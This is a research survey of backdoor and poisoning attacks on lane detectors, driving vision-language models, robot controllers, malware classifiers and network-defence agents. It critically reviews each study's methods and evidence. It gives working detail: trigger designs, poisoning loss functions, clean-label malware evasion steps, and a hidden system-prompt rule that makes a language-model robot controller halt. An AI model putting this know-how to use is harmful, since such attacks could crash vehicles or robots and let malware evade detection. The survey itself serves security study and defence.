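In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) moved from tests on photographs to tests on vehicles. Their trigger is a pair of traffic cones in an arrangement they could not find in common traffic datasets. Cones are a good choice because they don't look out of place on a road.

Han and colleagues poisoned the data in two ways. The simpler one adds the cones to an image and draws the lane boundaries in the wrong place, which a careful annotator could spot. The other takes advantage of training software that shrinks images before using them. The attacker alters a photograph of a right-hand bend so subtly that it still looks normal, and labels it correctly. Shrinking the photograph turns it into an image of a left-hand bend with cones, but the label still describes a right-hand bend. The attacker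 has to know which shrinking function the victim uses, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors they checked used one of two types.

A lane detector outputs lines instead of a label, so Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. Without a backdoor, the average error on 50 images with cones was between 0.8° and 3.1°, depending on the detector. With mislabelled images in the training data, it rose to between 18.5° and 25.7°. As few as 20 poisoned images out of 3,626 produced errors of 15.8° to 24.6°. The shrinking attack produced errors of 21.3° to 34.9°. A car that travelled 25° off course for ten metres would end up about four metres to one side, more than the width of a typical lane.

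The researchers then ran the attack on a small unmanned ground vehicle and on a Baidu Apollo development car, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. This is strong evidence that the attack can work physically, but it tells us little about how often, because the road results are pictures, some taken with the cones at different distances, with no count of runs. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but that figure is for a public dataset.

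Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found that existing attacks weaken as the viewpoint, weather and lighting change. They replaced the fixed object used as a trigger in those attacks with a shapeless pattern that mud on the road or the lens can imitate. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 25.15% over earlier methods in digital and physical tests. The backdoor may be harder to keep hidden, since one that responds to many shapes of mud is more likely to activate by accident during the developer's own tests.

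### Vision-language models

More recent attacks target vision-language models, a newer kind of model that takes images and a written question and replies in text. Car developers are interested in these models because they can describe a scene, predict what other road users will do and suggest a plan. The triggers in the 2025 and 2026 attacks below are digital edits to images, so in that respect these studies are further from real driving conditions than the lane-detection work.

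In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used faint reflections, like those on a windscreen, as the trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training images in DriveLM, a set of questions about driving scenes, and fine-tuned two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The trigger makes a model delay its answer by first giving an irrelevant story or a fake update notice.

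Success rates ranged from 0% to 45.8%, depending on the details of the attack. For example, a reflected car made the smaller model produce the update notice 45.8% of the time but the story only 4.5% of the time. These are low rates for an attacker who controls a tenth of the data and uses matching reflections in training and testing.

It is also uncertain how dangerous the delay would be. In one case the larger model's answers grew from an average of 176.7 words to 228.8. If a car's computer generated 50 words a second (an invented figure), the extra 52 words would take about a second, in which a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres. But the normal answer would already take three and a half seconds, and a sensible designer would not make emergency braking wait for it. The attack would matter more if the system used short answers for urgent decisions, because a long preamble would then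 multiply the response time.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, report much higher success rates against DriveVLM, a vision-language model for driving. Their trigger combines graffiti on a wall with a question translated into another language, and the model misbehaves only when both are present. They use an image generator to add the graffiti to the training pictures in varying styles and places. Averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded 86.67% of the time on the smaller version of DriveVLM and 90% on the larger. The false alarm rate was at most 0.19% on average. The backdoored model scored better than the original on most measures of clean performance, so a buyer would not detect the backdoor by checking for a drop in quality.

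Requiring both halves of the trigger makes accidental activation rare, but it also makes the backdoor harder for an attacker to set off. Anyone can paint graffiti on a wall, but the question usually comes from the car's own software or its driver. A car that always asks in English would never complete the trigger, whereas for a driver who uses the other language every day, the graffiti alone is enough.

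### Published attacks on commercial cars

The closest measured comparison with products involves adversarial examples rather than backdoors. The attackers made stickers that exploit weaknesses in ordinary sign detectors, hoping that the cars would have the same weaknesses. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions.

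Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks meant to hide signs from cars (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed the attack stickers using two publicly available detectors, then drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They tested each car only on signs it could recognise, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and ran each combination three times.

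Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers moved their attacks from one academic model to another. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. Three runs per combination cannot rule out an attack that works occasionally, because one with a true success rate of 30% would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car from five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

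Wang and colleagues found a feature of the cars that academic tests had missed. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization: once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign's position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a fake sign appear, it has to work only once. If an approach contains $m$ such moments and the attack works at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances of success for hiding and appearing attacks are

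$$H=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad A=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. The formulas treat the moments as independent, but a sticker that works at one moment is likely to work at the next, so the real gap between the two attacks is probably smaller.

The effect is still large when the researchers apply the formula to outdoor measurements of printed stickers. The table shows how often each attack hid a stop sign from an academic detector that the attacker had full knowledge of.

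| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did poorly on commercial cars. Their data also point to another cause, because the one car without this memory resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had it. A simpler explanation for much of the drop in success is that stickers designed on one model often fail on another, particularly when the second is a closed commercial product.

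A backdoor does not have to transfer, because the attacker has planted it in the model that the car uses. The 6.67% figure therefore does not estimate how often a backdoor would work. The attacker instead has to get the backdoor into that model.

Memory would also affect a backdoor. The BadNets sticker is about the size of a Post-it note, or 7.5 cm wide, while a US stop sign is usually about 75 cm wide. When the sign is 40 pixels wide in the camera image, the sticker is only 4. The car might well recognise the stop sign before it can detect the trigger, and a car with this kind of memory would then keep the correct answer. An attacker would do better with a larger trigger, or with a payload that makes a false sign appear.

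### From a wrong perception to a crash

Sign memory is one of several things that can stop a perception error from causing an accident. Many systems also track objects over successive frames, so a single misread frame may have no effect. A map may already contain the stop sign. Radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can detect a vehicle that the camera has missed, though neither can read a speed limit. The planner, which chooses the car's path, may reject a sudden swerve or slow the car when its inputs conflict. In most cars on sale, a human driver is also supposed to watch the road. For some of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, an attack counted as successful if the display merely failed to show the right symbol at the right time, and a driver who saw the real sign could still have stopped.

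How much these layers help depends on where the backdoor is. Tracking is good at removing brief errors, but a sticker that stays in view can cause the same error in every frame. Maps and extra sensors don't help against Yu and Liu's backdoor, because it is in the policy that decides how to drive and can cause a crash even when the policy receives accurate information about the traffic. A separate emergency brake might prevent the crash, provided it does not depend on the same model. Vision-language models could remove some of the existing checks. In their paper on the graffiti trigger, Wang and colleagues point out that these models handle perception and planning together, whereas modular systems isolate risks in separate components.

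None of the backdoor experiments described here tested a production car's complete software with its normal safeguards running. Han and colleagues came closest by testing a backdoored lane detector on real vehicles, but their tests do not show how often a tracker, a map or a safety driver would have prevented an accident. Commercial sign-recognition software is generally closed, so outside researchers cannot easily retrain it with poisoned data. Apollo and openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars, are open source, and Han and colleagues note that both have used the kinds of lane detector attacked in their study. Researchers could install a backdoored detector in either system, test it on a closed track with the safeguards on, and count how many runs with the trigger present end with the car out of its lane.

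## Tests on robots, in simulation and on hardware

Commercial driving software is mostly closed, but much robotics research runs on parts that anyone can download or rent. Each of the common ways to build a robot controller depends on somebody else's work:

- Policies trained in a simulator. The robot learns by trial and error in software, which is cheaper and safer than practising on hardware. The user has to trust whoever wrote the simulator.
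- World models. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. A controller can practise or plan inside those predictions, so the user has to trust whoever trained the network.
- Vision-language-action models. A single network takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Users typically download a pretrained base model and fine-tune it for their own robot.
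- Language models as controllers. A language model reads a text summary of the robot's surroundings and chooses the next command or plan. The user may rent it as an online service and never see the instructions that the provider has given it.

### A malicious simulator

SleeperNets works by changing the agent's rewards, which a simulator often cannot do. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the robot's next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor from inside the simulator without changing or seeing the rewards.

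The Daze attack relies on random actions working badly in almost every task. At a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action $a^+$, the simulator removes the trigger and returns the same state again without moving the robot, so the agent loses nothing by complying. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for a while and executes random ones. The robot then falls over or drives into something, which the victim's own reward function penalizes.

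The number of random steps depends on how far the agent's action $a$ was from the target:

$$n=\lceil k\,\lVert a-a^+\rVert_\infty\rceil,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest gap in any one component of the action and the brackets mean rounding up. With $k=8$ and commands between −1 and 1, a miss of 0.5 costs four steps and the largest possible miss costs sixteen. The agent therefore does better as it gets closer to the target, which helps it to find one exact value in a continuous range. Rathbun and colleagues prove much the same guarantee about optimal policies as for SleeperNets.

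On three simulated MuJoCo robots, with the trigger in 1% of steps, Daze had an ASR of 92.4% to 98.5%. TrojDRL reached at most 65.5% and SleeperNets at most 7.5%, even though both could change the rewards. Those two attacks were designed for games with a few buttons, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous control themselves, so a better adaptation might close some of the gap. The evidence that the punishment drives Daze's success is stronger, since raising $k$ from 1 to 16 on one of the robots raised the ASR from 40% to 96%.

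The researchers then tested two tasks on hardware. In one, a wheeled Turtlebot2 has to wait for another Turtlebot before crossing an intersection. In the other, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The researchers trained both policies entirely in simulation on depth-camera images, with a small plus-shaped object as the trigger. For the hardware tests, they cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

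In simulation, the ASR averaged 92.3% in the intersection task and 93.2% in the waiter task, over five training runs each. The hardware evidence consists of videos, plus velocity measurements from two runs per task. In one video, the Turtlebot begins to stop for the other robot, but once the trigger is in view it drives on and hits that robot. The Fetch robot turns sharply left, crashes into a wall and drops the ball. Rathbun and colleagues describe this as the first backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent to work on a real robot. The hardware results are good evidence that such a backdoor can carry over, but two runs per task are too few to show whether it works as often as in simulation, because a backdoor that worked half the time would still succeed in both runs a quarter of the time.

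The tests also favoured the attacker. Rathbun and colleagues built the real room to match the simulated one, with nearly the same dimensions and flat walls to hide the background. They chose "accelerate" as the target action because they knew it would cause a crash at this intersection. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose simulator has to choose the action before knowing what the victim's robot will do, and driving forward is harmless for some robots.

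A victim might still struggle to notice the attack. Robotics teams often add random noise and disturbances to their simulations so that policies cope with real conditions, and an attacker could disguise the triggers and random actions as part of this randomness. The projection defence of Bharti and colleagues needs observations from a clean environment, which a victim who has only the malicious simulator cannot collect. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, because the user can inspect the code.

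Some agents learn from recorded runs instead of acting in a simulator. *TrojanTO* (2025) attacks one family of these agents, trajectory optimisation models, which treat control as predicting the next item in a sequence. Attacks that manipulate rewards throughout training are largely ineffective against these models, so TrojanTO modifies the model after training. It needs to poison only 0.3% of the trajectories, and it works on three architectures.

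### Poisoned world models

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who releases a poisoned world model and then loses all access. The victim trains or runs a controller on it using only clean data. This is harder than poisoning a policy, because the world model does not choose actions. The attacker has to shape its predictions so that the victim's controller chooses the target action.

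A world model has an encoder $e$, which compresses an observation $o$ into an internal state $z$, and a predictor $f$, which estimates the next state after an action. The attacker picks an ordinary internal state $z^*$ as an anchor and a low-value state $z^{\text{trap}}$. Besides the usual training loss, the poisoned model minimises

$$\lVert e(T(o))-z^*\rVert^2,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert f^{(j)}(z^*,a^+)-z^*\rVert^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\neq a^+}\lVert f(z^*,a)-z^{\text{trap}}\rVert^2,$$

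where $T$ adds the trigger and $f^{(j)}$ means $j$ predictions in a row. The first term sends every triggered image to the anchor. The second makes the target action appear to keep the robot safely there, and the third makes every other action appear to lead into the trap. A fourth term makes the trap hard to leave. When the victim trains a policy inside these predictions, the policy learns that $a^+$ is the only good action at the anchor, although it has never met the trigger.

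Other controllers have no trained policy and instead search for a good plan at every step. For these, Riaño and colleagues replaced the trap with a term that imitates the planner's search and pulls the selected plan towards $a^+$. The table covers both kinds of controller. The cosine measures how closely the triggered actions point in the attacker's chosen direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

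| Task | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (planner, success rate) | 81% | 78% | 10.7% | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom (planner, success rate) | 88% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.89 |
| PushT (planner, success rate) | 90% | 82% | 1.3% | 0.88 |
| Cube (planner, success rate) | 72% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 0.69 |
| Walker walk (policy, return) | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 |
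| Cheetah run (policy, return) | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quadruped walk (policy, return) | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 |
| Walker run (policy, return) | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 |

The same visual patch barely affected unpoisoned models. The score for Walker walk stayed at 940 and the score for Cheetah run fell from 887 to 875, so the patch did not simply confuse the controller. The quadruped lost about a quarter of its normal performance, but a victim would notice the loss only by comparing it with a clean model.

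In the Walker run test, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the victim then trained it to run. Four of the six joints still followed the attacker's command and the other two moved the opposite way, but the robot failed just as badly. An attacker who does not know the victim's task may therefore be able to disable a robot more reliably than steer it.

Retraining the world model on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. On Reacher, it reduced the share of triggered steps that closely matched the target from 95% to 39%, but the robot still succeeded only 8% of the time with the trigger, compared with 81% without it. On Walker walk, the share stayed at 100%. A much higher learning rate removed the backdoor but also lowered the normal return from about 950 to 670.

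These tests all took place in simulation. Most of the triggers were edits to the camera image, and one changed the robot's colour inside the simulator. Riaño and colleagues also tried a very faint pattern, which the encoder could not reliably distinguish from ordinary images. The attack still took over the controller, but the model's success rate without the trigger became erratic, averaging 45%. Noise from a real camera would probably make faint triggers even harder to use.

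### Vision-language-action models

*BadVLA* (2025) is an early attack on vision-language-action models. It assumes that the victim has outsourced the training. The attacker trains the vision part to represent triggered images very differently from clean ones, then freezes it and trains the rest of the model on clean data. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives input unlike any it was trained on, and the robot moves incoherently. The attack success rate on simulated tasks averaged 96% to 98%, with a coloured block, a mug or a stick as the trigger.

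These results apply when the victim uses the model as delivered. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BadVLA models on clean data, as a normal user would, and the average attack success rate fell to 31.7% on the LIBERO set of simulated tasks. The BadVLA paper claims that its attack withstands fine-tuning, so whether the backdoor survives probably depends on how much retraining the user does and on which parts of the model.

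The researchers' own attack, INFUSE, exploits the fact that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model much more than others. They fine-tuned a clean model for several purposes and measured how much each part changed. The vision and language components changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements or read the robot's joint positions. INFUSE plants the backdoor only in the stable components, using demonstrations in which an everyday object, such as a blue mug, is the trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate on LIBERO was 95.3%, compared with 42.2% for poisoning the whole model and 10.8% for poisoning only the parts that change most. This is strong evidence that the placement preserves the backdoor.

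Zhou and colleagues also tested INFUSE on a Franka Research 3, a real robot arm, with three tabletop tasks. They report an average ASR of 79.8%, but this number needs some unpacking. It comes from a formula that BadVLA also uses:

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\left(1-\frac{s_t}{s_t^0}\right)\frac{s_c}{s_c^0}\right),$$

where $s_t$ and $s_c$ are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and $s_t^0$ and $s_c^0$ are those of an unpoisoned model. It measures the proportion of the robot's normal success that disappears, with a deduction if the model also gets worse without the trigger.

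| Task | Unpoisoned model, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over (real arm) | 46% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel (real arm) | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Pick an object into a box (real arm) | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |
| Average, real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |
| Average, LIBERO simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

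The highest ASR on the real arm was on a task that the robot failed 82% of the time even without the trigger. The trigger lowered average success by 92 percentage points in simulation but by only 23 on hardware, mostly because the real robot's success rate was already low. If every success with the trigger present means that the backdoor failed to fire, it failed about 18% of the time on the arm and 3% in simulation. Zhou and colleagues give percentages rather than counts of trials, though figures such as 43.0% and 17.0% would fit 100 trials per setting. With that many trials, a fall from 44% to 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

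The attack success rate also doesn't distinguish between an arm that makes the attacker's chosen movement and one that fumbles. Failing to pick up a cup and swinging at a person would both count as successes, though the second is far more dangerous. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) cites several other attacks that aim at more specific behaviour, including a "goal-oriented" attack that uses physical objects as triggers.

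### A rule in the system prompt

In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a robot controller without training anything. Their attacker sells access to a customised language model and writes its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. The prompt includes a hidden rule to output a harmful command if the robot's recent actions include a certain sequence of three movements. The language model's weights are unchanged, so the backdoor is a property of the whole controller. The user cannot inspect the prompt, but the platform that hosts the service could scan for such rules.

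Obidov and colleagues used the Gazebo simulator to test a backdoor whose payload was an emergency stop. The robot had four minutes to leave a room. They tested every combination of three four-legged robot models, three room layouts and three language models, running each ten times with the trigger and ten times without, for 270 runs of each kind. With the trigger, the robot failed to leave in 269 runs. In the other run, it started so close to the door that it left before the trigger arrived. Without the trigger, it got out in 240 runs.

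The near-perfect score is unsurprising, because the experiment tests whether a capable language model follows an explicit instruction. About 11% of the runs would probably have failed anyway. A real attacker would find it harder to deliver the trigger. The researchers inserted the three movements into the robot's history by hand after its first twenty steps, but an attacker would have to wait for the robot to make them or arrange obstacles that force it to. With six possible commands, there are 216 sequences of three, so a robot that chose at random would produce any given sequence about every 216 steps, while a robot heading for a door might never produce it.

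Obidov and colleagues also describe TrojanRobot, a 2024 attack on robot arms that replaces one component of the software with a compromised vision-language model. An object in the camera's view, such as a yellow CD, triggers the attack. An attacker can supply this trigger far more easily than a sequence of movements.

### What changes on hardware

Sensor noise alone may not protect a real robot from a trigger that is a solid object. Rathbun and colleagues found that the real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but that this had little effect on how well the policy worked. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately degraded the simulated camera images, heavy compression lowered INFUSE's attack success rate from 95.3% to 87.5%, and strong random noise lowered it to 91.5%.

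Calibration could matter more, because a camera at a slightly different angle from the one in training will show the trigger in a different place and at a different size. The attacker can prepare for this by varying the trigger's position, size and depth values, as Rathbun and colleagues did. A policy trained in simulation is useless unless it also works on hardware, so the victim will try to make the simulator realistic, which may also help a backdoor learned there carry over to hardware.

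A trigger in the action history does not depend on the camera. If the history records commands, as it does in the language-model controller, a slipping foot or a dirty lens cannot corrupt it. A controller that recorded measured movements instead would be harder for the attacker to predict.

How long the trigger is present also matters. When Riaño and colleagues showed it to the Reacher arm for only 100 steps in the middle of each run, the arm behaved as the attacker intended during those steps, then recovered and completed its task. The Fetch robot could not have recovered, because it had dropped the ball. Physical damage can outlast the trigger even if the controller returns to normal immediately.

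Safety stops would block only some payloads. An independent bumper switch or proximity sensor that cuts the motors could prevent the Turtlebot's collision. It would not help with an arm that keeps failing to pick up a cup, or with an attack that triggers an emergency stop, since the safety system also works by stopping the robot. Obidov and colleagues plan to try their attack on a real four-legged robot and a humanoid. Those tests would be most informative if the robot had to produce the trigger sequence by itself, over many hours of ordinary work.

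## Experiments on malware detectors and network defence agents

An attacker who wants to poison a car's lane detector must first get access to its training data, whereas antivirus companies collect much of their training data from the public. Online platforms let any user upload a file, label it as malware or harmless by running several antivirus engines on it, and supply the labelled file to companies that train their own detectors. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) say in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that a company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, partly because harmless software is so varied. Malware authors can also upload files, and they have a motive to poison the detectors that would otherwise catch their malware.

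It is therefore more plausible that an attacker could get poisoned data into the training set of a malware detector than into that of a car or robot. But the attacker doesn't control the labels, so the attack has to work with correctly labelled samples (a "clean-label" attack). The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs, antivirus engines correctly label them benign, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then puts the same trigger into malware to get it past the detector.

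### Triggers that a working program can carry

The detectors that Severi and colleagues attacked don't run a program. They read a list of features from the file, such as its size and the number of sections it contains. A harmless program already offers plenty of evidence that it is harmless, so a detector gains little by learning the trigger as well. To get round this, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's decisions with Shapley values (the method that TooBadRL uses to choose its trigger). For each file, SHAP gives every feature a number, which is positive if the feature pushed the detector towards "malware" and negative if it pushed towards "benign". The attacker takes the features with the most total influence in either direction. For each one, the attacker then picks the value $v$ that minimises

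$$\frac{1}{c_v}+\sum_{x_v}|S_{x_v}|,$$

where $c_v$ is the number of times the value occurs in the data and the sum adds up the sizes of its SHAP numbers. This favours common values that the detector has no strong opinion about, so the poisoned files meet little resistance.

The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files. Placing a trigger of 8 of the 2,351 features in 1% of the training files (6,000 programs) cut a tree-based detector's accuracy on triggered malware to less than 3%. Since Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the clean detector had caught, this is an attack success rate (ASR) of over 97%. The attack needed a bigger trigger against a neural network, where 32 features gave an ASR of about 95%.

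Those experiments let the attacker set any feature to any value found in harmless files. An attacker can't do this with real programs, because a program must still run after the trigger is added, and malware must still do its damage. Most EMBER features are also hashed, meaning that a function has scrambled text from the file into counts, and it is hard to work out which edit would produce a desired count. Severi and colleagues could directly edit only 35 features, and could change 17 of those without affecting the others.

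With only those 17, an attacker who could query the tree-based detector but not inspect its internals achieved an attack success rate of about 55% at the same poisoning rate. A much weaker attacker, with a substitute model, a fifth of the training data and a less conspicuous trigger, lowered the detector's accuracy on triggered malware by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 40 points at 4%.

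Severi and colleagues tested whether the edited programs still worked by trying to add triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and running the results in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors what a program does. Some files could not take the trigger because they already exceeded the file size it required. Every harmless program that took the trigger kept its benign label, but only 61–66% of the malware still behaved maliciously. The researchers estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malware. These failures are a limited obstacle, because an attacker can discard the programs that fail before releasing anything, or write new malware to suit the trigger.

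The attack also worked on PDF files and Android apps. When it was limited to edits that can be made to real files, the attack success rate was about 79% on PDF files at 1.5% poisoning and 57% on Android apps at 2%.

In the tests of defences, the trigger that was harder to filter out worked less often. It copies a combination of values that many harmless programs already have. Most triggers in this field need to be rare, but this one only needs to be rare in malware, because a harmless program that happens to contain it still gets the right label. Conspicuous triggers made from the 17 features got 44% of malware past the tree-based detector and 59% past the neural network, compared with 17% and 15% for the copied combination. A standard outlier filter found all 6,000 poisoned files when they contained the conspicuous triggers, but it also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 harmless files.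 When the poisoned files contained the copied combination, the filter found about 200 of them.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, observed that an attacker has no reason to protect other people's malware. A backdoor that lets all malware through changes the detector more than the attacker needs. They therefore looked for a trigger that works only in combination with features the attacker's own programs already share.

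Let $T$ be the attacker's malware, $R$ all other malware and $B$ harmless apps, with a star for the same files after adding the trigger $m$. The attacker minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\ell(T^*,\text{benign})+\lambda_2\,\ell(R^*,\text{malware})+\lambda_3\,\ell(B^*,\text{benign})+\lambda_4\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for giving a file the stated label, and the last term keeps the trigger small. Yang and colleagues weighted the first term five times as heavily as the next two, so protecting the attacker's malware came first. The best trigger depends on the poisoned detector and the poisoned detector depends on the trigger, so the attacker improves each in turn on a local copy.

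Yang and colleagues used a dataset of 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. Across ten families, the attack success rate ranged from 74.2% to 97.9% when the attacker knew the detector's design and had all its training data. They then tested three of the families under harder conditions.

| Attack success rate | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
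|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has full knowledge | 97.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Attacker has 10% of the training data | 95.0% | 75.0% | 49.4% |
| Detector has trained on two-thirds of the family | 99.6% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Trigger built into real app code | 92.5% | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Other malware, same real-code trigger | 13.3% | 4.1% | 41.8% |

For the real-code tests, Yang and colleagues collected working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted those that produced the features they wanted. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the detector's 10,000 features. Each piece also added some unwanted features, but the attack still worked fairly well. It was less selective for the Tencentprotect family because that family resembles other malware.

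The selective backdoor was much harder to find than an ordinary one. MNTD, a method that learns to recognise backdoored models from thousands of examples, scored 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor on the same Android data. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Against the selective backdoor in real code, MNTD scored between 0.48 and 0.57. A company might still notice the poisoned apps, because the triggers for the ten families had 17 to 47 features and the average app has only about 50, although some have around 200.

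Yang and colleagues also split the apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date, to keep changes in malware over time from affecting the results. But those changes are why antivirus companies retrain their detectors.

### Attacks on newer detectors

The detectors in both studies read a hand-designed list of features. Newer detectors often read a program's raw bytes instead, and companies may update them by fine-tuning on newly collected files. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks such a detector. The attacker knows nothing about the detector's design but, before the update, can submit files and see the maliciousness score each one receives.

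The attack has an extra step. Before adding the trigger, the attacker makes each harmless program look more like malware to the detector, by searching for bytes $\delta$ that solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(g(x,\delta)),\text{benign}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the program, $g$ inserts the bytes where they do not affect how it runs, and $f$ is the detector. The program is still harmless and labelled "benign", but the detector now gives that label a low probability. Fine-tuning corrects this by teaching the detector to associate the label with the trigger, the only feature that all the poisoned files share. The search starts from random bytes because pieces of real malware might cause the antivirus engines to change the label.

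Xin and colleagues report that this greatly increases the attack success rate over using the trigger alone, particularly when few files are poisoned. The files remained valid programs, outside antivirus engines still classified them as benign, and the defences tested gave limited protection. The method does carry a risk for the attacker, because if the company uses its own detector to help label files, a file made to look malicious to that detector could lose its benign label.

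Researchers are still studying how to choose the trigger's values. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) separates this choice from the choice of features and compares selection methods by how well the attack works and how easily a filter finds the poisoned files.

### Agents that defend a network

A malware detector classifies a single file as malicious or harmless, while an autonomous network defence agent makes a series of decisions, such as inspecting a computer, removing malware, restoring a machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy. Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning in simulators because letting them learn by trial and error on a working network would be reckless. CybORG is one such simulator; it is open source, and the CAGE challenges are public competitions built on it. In the second challenge, CAGE-2, the agent defends 13 computers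 in three subnetworks and loses points as an intruder takes them over.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* uses CAGE-2 as one of its seven environments and fixes a weakness in SleeperNets, an earlier attack by the same researchers. SleeperNets can push rewards far outside their normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A victim can flag such rewards, and many training programs clip or rescale rewards anyway, which would defeat the attack.

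The new attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the normal range and falsifies the record of what the agent did. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays an episode as usual, and a second network, trained by the attacker, estimates how good each action was.
2. The attacker selects a small share of the steps, favouring those where the agent's action was much better or much worse than average, and adds the trigger to the recorded observations.
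3. Where the action was a good one, the attacker replaces it in the record with the target action. Bad actions stay as they are.
4. The attacker sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is now the target, and to the lowest if it is not. The reward on the previous step changes to compensate, as far as the limits allow.

The agent then learns from this record that the target action led to the good results that some other action really produced. In the idealised version of the attack, with $s$ for a clean state and $\tilde{s}$ for the same state with the trigger, the values of the actions become

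$$Q(\tilde{s},a^+)=\max_{a}Q(s,a)+b,\qquad Q(\tilde{s},a)=Q(s,a)-p\quad\text{for }a\neq a^+,$$

where the bonus $b$ and the penalty $p$ are never negative. The target action inherits the value of the best action available, so it comes out on top however costly it would really be. Rathbun and colleagues prove this, and also that the best policy for clean states does not change.

In CAGE-2, the attack aimed to make the defender do nothing, which is what an intruder would want. With 1% of training steps poisoned, Q-Incept's ASR averaged 93.2% over five runs, compared with 5.6% for TrojDRL and 0.1% for SleeperNets under the same reward limits. Without the step that rewrites actions, Q-Incept's ASR fell below 5%. The full attack reached 30.6% at 0.5% poisoning and 100% at 1.5%. Training took five million steps, so poisoning 1% meant falsifying about 50,000 of them.

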